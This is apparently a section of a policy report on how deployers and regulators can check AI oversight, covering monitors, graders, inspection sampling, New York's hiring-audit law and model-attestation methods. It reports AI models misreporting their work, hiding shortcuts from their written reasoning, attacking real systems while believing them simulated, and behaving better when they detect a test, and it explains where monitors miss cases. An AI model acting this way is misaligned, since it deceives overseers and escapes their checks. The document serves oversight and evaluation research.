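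AISI used this method on a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests of AI models. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. A deployer that repeatedly revises its monitor should set aside some examples for the final test, for the same reason that makers of medical software lock away test scans.

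Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, for incidents like the four described above. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Reading those at one minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

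That result is reassuring, but a monitor that finds all four known incidents could still have a true detection rate below 50%. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the models could have reached the internet, but it left out a set that it should have included. One of the missing transcripts contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. Before trusting a count of alerts, a deployer should compare the number of actions the monitor examined with the number in the agents' logs.

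The wider evidence is thin. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. During AISI's pre-release tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make agents easy to monitor. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### AI graders

A monitor looks for harmful actions, while an AI grader judges quality, for example whether a discharge letter omits an allergy. Its raw results can be very misleading, because a grader makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose experts check 500 letters and find errors in 50. The grader flags 40 of those 50 and also flags 27 of the 450 sound letters, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 94%. The hospital then runs it on 10,000 new letters, and it flags 10% of them. A standard formula corrects for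 the grader's mistakes:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true error rate = (0.10 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) ≈ 5.4%

Without the correction, the error rate would have appeared nearly twice as high. The correction works only while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a new letter format raised the grader's specificity to 96% and it still flagged 10% of letters, the true error rate would be 7.9%. The hospital therefore has to repeat the expert check after a change to the grader, the letters or the model that writes them.

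A model's description of its own work can also mislead people who check a grader's flags. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first took a grader's flags for false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked sound. On a closer look, peralice found that the code used different numbers from those the model had reported. Reviewers should compare a flagged description with the code, payment or patient record it describes.

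### Written reasoning and interpretability as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it. A statement such as "I will skip this check to save time" is a good reason to investigate. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent did the check.

Training can make the absence of such statements even less informative. If a provider penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also affects what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them. Anyone who counted only the stated shortcuts would then wrongly conclude that the model had improved. A deployer that buys a model can ask the provider whether any training penalties could have affected the reasoning in this way, though it can't easily verify the answer.

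A model's reasoning can also be wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. By the same logic, if a bank's agent deletes an account and the agent's reasoning describes it as a test account, the investigator should check whether it was one.

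Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the numbers a model computes between input and output and try to identify what they represent. These tools could in principle reveal something the model's written reasoning omits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used them on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, meaning that this awareness appeared to shape an actual choice. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

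These scores are hard to check because nobody has ground truth for what a model represents internally. cheema also objects that Anthropic did not report in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The tools also require access to the model's internals, and a hospital or bank that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have it. For now, interpretability can help a provider decide what to investigate, but a deployer can't use it to show an inspector that an agent is safe.

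### Systems that suspect a test

Validation assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in testing. A haemorrhage detector cannot behave differently because it is being tested, but a generative model may detect a test from its wording or from an artificial-looking task. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety lab Apollo Research showing that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability.

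A model's suspicion that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. peralice measured this effect on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work and one chosen task. If the result held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its rate of shortcuts about fivefold.

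It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real system for a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but the systems they entered were real.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests remain informative only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. O'Brien warns policymakers that some models can already adjust their answers to appear less capable or more cooperative than they are.

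A deployer can run the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test, and report both results. It can build tests from its own past cases, which look more natural than invented ones. It can also run the agent silently on current work, recording the actions it proposes without carrying them out. Silent running is less informative for long tasks, because each step depends on the effects of earlier ones. The deployer should therefore start with narrow permissions and widen them only as results from real use accumulate.

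### Grade

Permission limits are a partly established practice in every field if software outside the model enforces them. The limits are numbers or lists, and an inspector can test them by attempting a forbidden action to see whether the software blocks it. Measurements of how much harm the limits prevent in working deployments are missing.

Random sampling of agents' actions is partly established for common errors that reviewers can check against a record, such as a payment to the wrong account. The deployer can set a maximum error rate, and an inspector can recheck the same sample. Sampling is unproven for free text, where experts may disagree, and unsuitable for finding rare harm.

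Human approval of consequential actions is unproven in every field, because it has no agreed pass mark and there is no evidence that reviewers catch agents' harmful actions in real use. Kang's graduated review of code is also unproven, because its numerical thresholds set when a firm may relax review but do not measure whether reviewers catch faulty code. The OCC's ranking of risks is unproven too, since two examiners could reasonably rank the same agent differently.

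Automated monitors and AI graders are unproven in every field. An inspector could repeat a test with known harmful examples, but there is no agreed minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms. Anthropic's search shows that very large-scale monitoring is feasible, but it took place after the incidents and does not show that a monitor would have prevented them.

A system's written reasoning and interpretability are unproven as evidence that it is safe, in every field. Comparing a system's behaviour with and without signs that it is being tested is also unproven, because there is no agreement on how large a difference is acceptable.

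## How a regulator can check that oversight works

A regulator has to find out whether a firm's tests, records and alarms are genuine, usually during a short visit by staff who know the system less well than the firm does. The table orders seven methods by what a good result proves, from the existence of written rules to performance over several years. The costs are rough estimates for one system at one firm.

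| Method | What a good result proves | Access and skill needed | Cost | How a firm could pass without effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading policies | Written rules exist | Documents; knowledge of the law | 1–2 days | It copies a good template that nobody follows |
| Reconstructing cases | What happened in those cases | Any record the inspector picks; knowledge of the work | 3 weeks for 59 records | It keeps perfect records of careless approvals |
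| Observing reviewers | How they work when watched | Site and screens; a specialist in the field | 2–3 days | Reviewers take more care that day |
| Running seeded errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Permission to insert outputs; specialists and a statistician | Weeks to months | Staff learn which cases are tests |
| Rehearsing a stop | The stop worked and the service continued that day | The running system; an engineer | 1 day, plus cover for the service | It schedules extra staff for the drill |
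| Retesting on unseen data | How well the system performs on the regulator's cases | The system; cases with ground truth; a statistician | Months for the first test set | It submits a better version than the one in use, or has reviewers who catch nothing |
| Continuous supervision | Whether the results hold over time | Standing access to data, meetings and staff; a dedicated team | Several salaries a year | It prepares the data that supervisors rely on |

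No single method checks both the system and the people overseeing it. If a retest shows that the haemorrhage tool misses 10% of bleeds, and seeded errors show that radiologists catch 60% of such misses, about 4% of bleeds go undetected.

### Sampling records

Suppose that in 5% of a bank's loan refusals, the log shows that the officer confirmed the model's recommendation without opening the applicant's file. An inspector who picks records at random will miss this fault only if every record picked is sound. With 59 records, the chance of that is:

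0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. Rarer faults need far more records:

| Share of cases with the fault | Records for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 years |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises the fault every time. An inspector who recognises it in only 70% of faulty records needs 85 records instead of 59. A sample of this size is also better for detecting a fault than for estimating how common it is. If 3 of the 59 records are faulty, the true share could be from about 2% to 14%.

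The calculation fails if the firm chooses the records. A bank that knows which files are faulty can leave them all out, and then an inspector will find no faults even in 1,000 records. An honest bank can cause the same problem by offering its tidiest files. Suppose it prepares a shortlist on which only 0.5% of the files have the fault. An inspector who picks 59 of these at random has a 26% chance of finding a faulty file, and may report that the fault is rare.

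The inspector can prevent this in four steps:

1. Ask for a list of every case in the period, before naming the fault of interest.
2. Compare the length of the list with a count that the AI team does not control, such as the number of applications in the bank's accounts.
3. Keep a copy of the list and pick from it with a random number generator.
4. Collect the records the same day, and check them against the log's hash chain if there is one.

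The second step matters most, because a bank could otherwise leave the faulty cases off the list. The inspector should also pick the cases for any proof drill.

### Tests on site

People work more carefully when someone is watching, but an inspector can measure the difference by comparing the time they take during a visit with the logs. If officers spent a median of 41 seconds on each refusal last month and spend four minutes during the visit, the visit is poor evidence of how they work on an ordinary day. Observation is more useful for finding practical obstacles, such as a screen that hides the list of debts.

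For a seeded-error test, the inspector should bring errors that the firm has never seen. Sixty errors are enough to tell good reviewers from poor ones. With a pass mark of 48 (80%), reviewers who catch 90% of errors will pass more than 99% of the time, and reviewers who catch 60% will pass less than once in 1,000 tests. The inspector also has to measure the false overrule rate in the same week.

A stop drill is most informative when nobody expects it. A clinic that knows the date can bring in extra radiologists to cover for the screening tool. If the inspector arrives on an ordinary morning and asks the senior radiologist to switch the tool off, the drill will show whether the clinic can read that day's mammograms without it. The inspector should agree in advance on conditions for ending the drill, so that it does not keep patients waiting.

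To retest a tool, a regulator needs cases that have known correct answers and that neither the provider nor the deployer has seen. For the haemorrhage tool, a regulator might collect 140 scans with a bleed and 140 without. If three radiologists each spend five minutes on every scan, the reading takes 70 hours of specialist time, and the regulator must also obtain and anonymise the scans. It can use the set for several products but must keep it secret. It should also add scans from the hospital under inspection, because that hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in the set.

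### What bank examiners ask

US bank examiners have started to inspect AI, mainly by asking questions. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank regulators published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could affect most of the industry. A common set of questions makes inspections more consistent, and risk tiers help examiners decide where to spend their time. But the answers and documents mostly show what a bank has written down.

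*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that federal supervisors were asking banks about controls, client data, vendors and plans for AI failures. One person told Reuters that AI comes up in every examination, and others said that regulators wanted to understand how banks use it and were not yet being prescriptive (The Daily Record, 2026). By October, supervisors were also asking about Chinese-developed technology and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The same article reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

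The OCC's framework of November 2026 gives federal examiners a common structure for their questions about AI. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely. Examiners' questions can therefore change what banks do, including what they test.

None of these reports describes examiners running tests of their own. A bank can truthfully say that it has a switch for its payment agent even if nobody has ever used it. Examiners could turn three of the concerns that PYMNTS lists into tests:

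| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can the bank shut the system down? | Ask staff to do it without notice and handle payments by hand for an hour |
| Can the system reach data beyond its authorised limits? | Try to open a forbidden customer record with the system's own permissions |
| Do the vendor's subcontractors meet the bank's standards? | Pick ten requests at random and ask the subcontractor for its records of them |

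### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the AI Act

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the use:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, sorting job applications and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications; otherwise normally a notified body |
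| A medical device such as the haemorrhage detector | Normally the notified body that already assesses it under medical device law |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. When it assesses a biometric system, it can examine the provider's training and test data, require further tests and run its own. It can also ask for access to the trained model, but only after other checks have proved insufficient.

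Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than assessment by a notified body, and the provider knows the system best. But the provider of a credit-scoring model profits if the model passes, and nobody outside the company has to repeat its tests before the sale. A notified body reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the provider chooses the body and pays its fees.

In both cases, the assessment covers the provider's system and paperwork but not the deployer's staff. A notified body can confirm that the haemorrhage tool lets radiologists reverse a result, but it does not test whether the radiologists at a particular hospital notice wrong results. No one has to assess in advance whether the hospital meets its duties under Article 26, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to check, possibly after an accident.

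### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has the longest record of enforcing outside audits of AI in one field. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

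#### What the audits measure

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Each group's rate is then compared with the highest:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

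*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

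Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, which can change the result greatly. If the tool in the example had also assessed 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

lowest rate = 40 ÷ (100 + 20) = 33%

highest rate = (40 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) = 50%

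The impact ratio could then range from 0.67 to 1. Where audits disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others.

The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, as 16% of the audit reports did. Some of those audits used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

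The audits also don't check human oversight, because they measure the tool's selections but not whether recruiters correct them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by stating that its recruiters give more weight to something else. A regulator should test such a statement before accepting it, because human decisions did not prevent discrimination in the European Commission's experiment with human resources and banking professionals.

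#### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, while others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. An inspector with the power to ask each employer which software it uses could distinguish the employers that broke the law from those that did not.

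Employers also have a reason not to publish. The study puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with poor results could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs much more. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a follow-up report for 2024. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place.

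#### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

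The comparison shows how unreliable document review can be without a fixed procedure, and it probably understates the problem. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from published research on employers that had posted audits, so the sample left out employers that had posted nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find the rest. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain, and the complaints people did make might not have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never got there. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

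The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out such audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including those to watch demonstrations of the tools and consult the technology office. It refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

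Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. This creates a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI, because an inspector can't sample decisions from a system that nobody has listed.

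### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with query-only access can send cases to a system and read its answers. Other kinds of access answer different questions about the haemorrhage tool:

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How many bleeds it misses in the auditor's scans | Whether it has seen those scans before, and whether patients get the same version |
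| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Whether the file is the one that passed validation, and which parts of a scan affect the result | Whether the hospital uses it properly |
| Training and test data | Whether test scans were also in the training data, and which patients are under-represented | How it performs on future patients |
| Staff and records | Whether radiologists correct it, and whether managers let them | Faults that nobody has noticed |

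An auditor who can only query a tool, and can't see its training data, may overestimate its accuracy. Suppose the auditor tests the tool on 400 scans, half of which the provider had used for training. If the tool is right on all of the training scans and on 85% of the others, it scores 92.5%. The auditor can't tell that this score is 7.5 points too high for new patients.

*Null Compliance* notes that employers usually rent hiring tools, and that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* leaves open whether an auditor can check training data through the model alone or whether the provider must disclose more. The same article finds two government checklists for buying AI fairly comprehensive, though they may not fully cover how people will work with the system.

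Access to staff and records is more useful for checking human oversight than access to a model's weights, because an auditor cannot learn from the weights that, for example, a radiologist has twenty seconds per scan. Weights are most useful for generative models and agents, where an auditor may want to look for behaviour that ordinary queries do not trigger. This takes powerful computers and rare skills, and the provider has to trust the auditor not to leak the model. Auditors can reduce the risk of a leak by working on the provider's premises.

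### Proving which model a firm tested or used

A retest is useless if the firm submits one model and uses another. Secure hardware offers a way to check this without giving the inspector the model:

1. When the model passes its test, the regulator records the hash of the model file.
2. In use, a special chip loads the model into a protected area that other software on the server cannot read or change, and calculates the hash of what it loaded.
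3. The chip signs a statement of that hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the two hashes.

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The firm commits to the model by publishing a value that depends on every weight but does not reveal any. It then calculates a proof that this model produced a given output from a stated input. The inspector can verify the proof quickly without seeing the weights. The firm can prove the model's score on an agreed test set in the same way.

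These checks differ widely in how much computing time they add. In benchmarks from 2024, the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. A zero-knowledge system from the same year, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grows in proportion to size, a proof for a model 100 times larger would take about a day. Proving every output of a large model is impractical, but an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample. At 15 minutes each, 59 proofs would take about 15 hours of computing.

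Secure hardware is cheaper but easier to defeat. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracts secret keys from protected servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the firm under inspection or its cloud supplier may have.

Even a sound proof covers only the computation. It can't show that the scan belonged to the right patient, that the test cases were realistic or that a radiologist looked at the result. A hospital could also run an approved model with proofs for some patients and an unapproved one for the rest. To detect that, the inspector has to compare the number of signed results with the number of scans.

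These methods would be most useful where a hospital or bank rents a model over the internet, because its own logs can't confirm which version the supplier ran. A signed statement from the supplier's hardware would confirm the version, if the supplier agrees to produce it.

### Continuous supervision

An inspector who visits once a year sees one version of a system that may change every month. Some regulators therefore supervise a firm all year round. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams read frequent reports, attend meetings and ask for anything else they need. They can work from the firm's offices, as OCC examiners often do, or from their own, as British bank supervisors mostly do.

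There are good reasons to supervise some users and providers of AI this way. Safety can deteriorate between inspections, for example when a supplier replaces a model without notice. A firm can prepare for a fixed annual inspection but not for a question that could come at any time. Supervisors who have known a bank for years are also more likely to notice that its override rate has fallen since a new manager arrived.

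The main limit is cost. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, a team of 15 costs $3 million a year. That is affordable for a few large banks or AI developers, whose failure could do far more damage, but not for hospitals. About three-quarters of the 2,562 US hospitals in the survey by Huang and others had predictive models, so assigning a full-time inspector to each of those would take about 1,900 people. A regulator could instead supervise the few companies that supply most of the software and inspect a random sample of hospitals. It could also collect monthly counts of flags and confirmed diagnoses from every hospital and run the control charts itself.

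Capture is a risk because supervisors have wide discretion and spend years with the same firm. They may come to share its view of what is reasonable, or hope for a better-paid job there. Regulators can rotate staff, but this wastes expertise. If a supervisor needs a year to learn how a bank works and moves on after three, they spend a third of their time there learning. A second team that occasionally repeats part of the work would cost less and could reveal supervisors who have become too lenient.

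People who understand both AI and a regulated field are also scarce, and AI companies can pay them more than regulators can. Regulators can share specialists, but this helps only if the regulators consult them, which New York City's department failed to do.

Constant supervision does not guarantee that a firm will fix its faults. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. A supervisor of AI would therefore need the power to limit or stop a system if the firm misses a deadline for fixing faults.

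### Grade

No field has proven that regulators can check whether oversight works by reading an organization's policies. The method has no pass mark, and two reviews of the same 32 companies in New York produced very different results. Observing reviewers is unproven for similar reasons.

In every field, random sampling of records is partly established as a way to find clearly defined faults, such as a file that the reviewer never opened. The regulator can set the sample size and the permitted number of faults, and a second inspector can check the same records. Evidence that such inspections reduce harm from AI is missing. Reconstructing a case to judge whether the oversight was good enough is an unproven practice.

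Seeded errors and stop drills are still unproven as regulators' tests in every field, because neither has an agreed pass mark or results from inspections of AI.

Retesting on unseen data is partly established for predictive systems in medicine and banking, where a regulator can set a numerical limit and repeat the test. It is unproven for generative models and agents. Conformity assessment under the AI Act is also unproven, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet and the standards are unfinished.

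The bias audits under Local Law 144 are unproven, because the law sets no pass mark and nobody has shown that the audits reduce discrimination.

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are partly established as evidence of which model ran. Anyone with the right data can repeat the check and see whether the hashes match, but no regulator has published results from using these methods. Continuous supervision of AI is unproven in every field because it depends on judgements that two teams could make differently.

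## Research that would establish the unproven practices

A regulator that demanded an 80% catch rate tomorrow could not justify the figure, because nobody knows what catch rate is achievable in each field or how much harm it prevents. Turning a promising practice into an enforceable rule takes six steps:

1. An agreed measure: researchers and regulators define what to count, such as the share of seeded missed bleeds that radiologists report.
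2. A reference test: someone builds a set of cases with known answers, so that different organisations can measure the same thing.
3. Replication: independent teams repeat the test at several sites to see how far the results depend on staff, patients and software.
4. A field trial: working sites with and without the practice compare harm, or something with a known link to harm.
5. A standard: a standards body writes down the procedure and a pass mark that the trial supports.
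6. Training: inspectors learn to repeat the test and show that they reach the same result.

AIM-NASH, an AI tool for drug research, has completed much of this path. It scores liver biopsies for fat, inflammation and scarring in clinical trials of MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. It uses an existing scoring system, and its validation studies used expert consensus as the reference. They found that pathologists who used the tool came about as close to the consensus as individual pathologists do, and the FDA (2025) then qualified the tool for such trials. Pathologists must still examine the whole slide before they accept or reject a score. The studies measured pathologist and tool together, so they do not show how often pathologists reject a wrong score.

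Four practices that need evidence are stuck much earlier:

| Practice | What exists | First missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Two measures (catch rate and false overrule rate) and many experiments | A reference test: a shared set of seeded errors for each field |
| Monitoring without ground truth | Many statistical tests for changes in data | An agreed measure that separates harmful changes from harmless ones |
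| Automated monitors | Two measures (detection rate and false alarm rate) | A reference test: harmful actions that the monitor's developers have never seen |
| Interpretability | Tools that examine a model's internal numbers | An agreed measure, because nobody has ground truth for what the numbers represent |

Of the unproven practices, interpretability is the furthest from being established. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists weak construct validity among the faults of AI risk measurement, meaning that a test for an abstract concept such as deception may measure something else. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by deliberately training a hidden fault into a model and asking a team to find it with interpretability tools. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

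A standards body short of time could skip the middle steps and write a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists may create an assumption of compliance without making oversight effective. Testing reviewers directly would show more, but it is expensive and needs specialists. They suggest combining the two, with tests where the checklist result is unclear. That would miss a bank whose officers are trained and have a stop button but approve everything, because the bank would clearly pass the checklist. Regulators should therefore also test a random share of the organisations that pass.

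Researchers differ on whether standards or assessment methods should come first. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) treats tools and metrics as a layer that serves existing standards and assessment procedures. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes phasing in obligations as methods mature and having evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Phasing in obligations is safer for human review, where a premature standard could keep a useless test in use for years, but it gives firms little reason to develop methods for duties they don't yet have.

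### A trial of two review arrangements

Suppose a benefits authority uses software to calculate payments, and an officer checks every decision. At present the officer sees the claim and the software's decision together. In the alternative arrangement, the officer enters an amount first and only then sees the software's figure. Existing experiments leave open whether this helps reviewers catch more errors at work, so the authority tests it with 70 officers in five offices:

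1. Experts recheck a random sample of past decisions from scratch and collect the software's errors, including those that no officer or claimant ever noticed. An office with 14 officers needs 280 different errors, because colleagues discuss cases. If 2% of decisions are wrong, this takes about 14,000 rechecks.
2. A computer randomly assigns half the officers in each office to each arrangement. All five offices use the same 280 errors, so most of the errors appear under both arrangements.
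3. Each officer receives 20 seeded errors, one for every 500 outputs. At 140 cases a day, the trial lasts about 14 weeks.
4. The researchers compare catch rates, false overrule rates and time per case, following an analysis plan that they published beforehand.

The authority wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size:

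errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 356, so the trial needs about 355 errors per arm if every result is independent. They aren't, because a careful officer catches most of the 20 errors and a careless one misses many. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different officers) to 1 (each officer catches everything or nothing). With a correlation of 0.05:

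errors per arm = 355 × [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05] = 355 × 1.95 ≈ 690

That is 35 officers per arm, plus a few more in case some leave. Giving each officer more errors saves fewer officers than one might expect:

| Errors per officer | Errors per arm | Officers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 515 | 52 |
| 20 | 690 | 35 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 22 |

With fewer than 18 officers per arm, no number of errors per officer would be enough. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If a pilot study found 0.10, the trial would need 52 officers per arm with 20 errors each.

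The higher catch rate could still leave claimants no better off. In 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, it would remove 20 more errors, but a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the false overrule rate would add about 20 new ones. Experts must therefore check a sample of the outputs that officers changed. If entering an amount first adds 30 seconds to a three-minute check, the authority would also need a sixth more officers.

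#### Realism, ethics and other fields

Officers in the trial do their ordinary work and encounter errors at almost the usual rate, unlike physicians in an experiment where half the cases contain wrong advice. The officers may still take more care because they know about the trial. That would affect both arms, so the difference between the arrangements is more trustworthy than either catch rate. The benefit may also fade if officers start entering a careless first guess. Comparing the first four weeks with the last four could reveal this.

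Seeded errors give only indirect evidence about wrong payments. To measure wrong payments directly, experts would need to recheck finished decisions in both arms. The better arrangement would cut missed errors from 0.8% to 0.6% of decisions, and detecting that takes about 27,000 rechecks per arm, even before allowing for differences between officers. At ten minutes each, the rechecks would take 4,500 hours per arm. The authority should run the seeded trial first and pay for the rechecks only if the new arrangement performs better.

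The ethical risks are modest, as long as the seeds trigger no real payments. Claimants in the comparison arm get the service they would have had anyway, and each officer spends about an hour on seeds. Officers should take part only if they consent, and their managers should never see individual results. A hospital that copied the trial might not know whether it counted as research, which needs approval, or as routine quality control. Britain's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) has called for greater clarity about when activities involving AI are research.

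Langer and colleagues expect results to transfer poorly between settings. A reviewer can check a benefit payment against a written rule, but a radiologist has to judge a faint patch on a scan. Researchers should repeat the trial in at least one hospital and one bank before anyone writes a general standard. At each site, they should also test reviewers without the software, because people's own skill mattered in earlier experiments.

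### A drift benchmark and blind tests for auditors

Testing methods that monitor AI without ground truth requires a shared collection of changes whose effects are known. Hospitals could contribute data from before and after dated events, such as a new scanner or a renamed laboratory test, along with diagnoses that doctors confirmed later. Each monitoring method would receive the data in order, without the diagnoses, and signal when performance had fallen. The organisers would score its delay and its false alarms on harmless changes, and keep half the events secret for later tests. If a method detects 40 of 50 harmful events, its true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Hospitals will mostly contribute changes that somebody noticed, so the organisers should also search old records for slow declines that were missed.

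Auditors need to be tested as well, since city and state reviews of the same New York companies produced very different results. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories take. Accredited bodies would run them under the international standard ISO/IEC 17043 and, where feasible, hide them in routine work. A bank that agreed to take part could plant faults in 20 of 40 case files and then invite an audit as usual.

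If the pass mark is 16 of the 20 faults, an auditor who recognises 90% of faults passes 96% of the time, but one who recognises only 70% still passes 24% of the time. Pooling three audits, with a pass mark of 49 out of 60, cuts the weaker auditor's chance of passing to about 3%. The files without faults show how often an auditor reports faults that do not exist.

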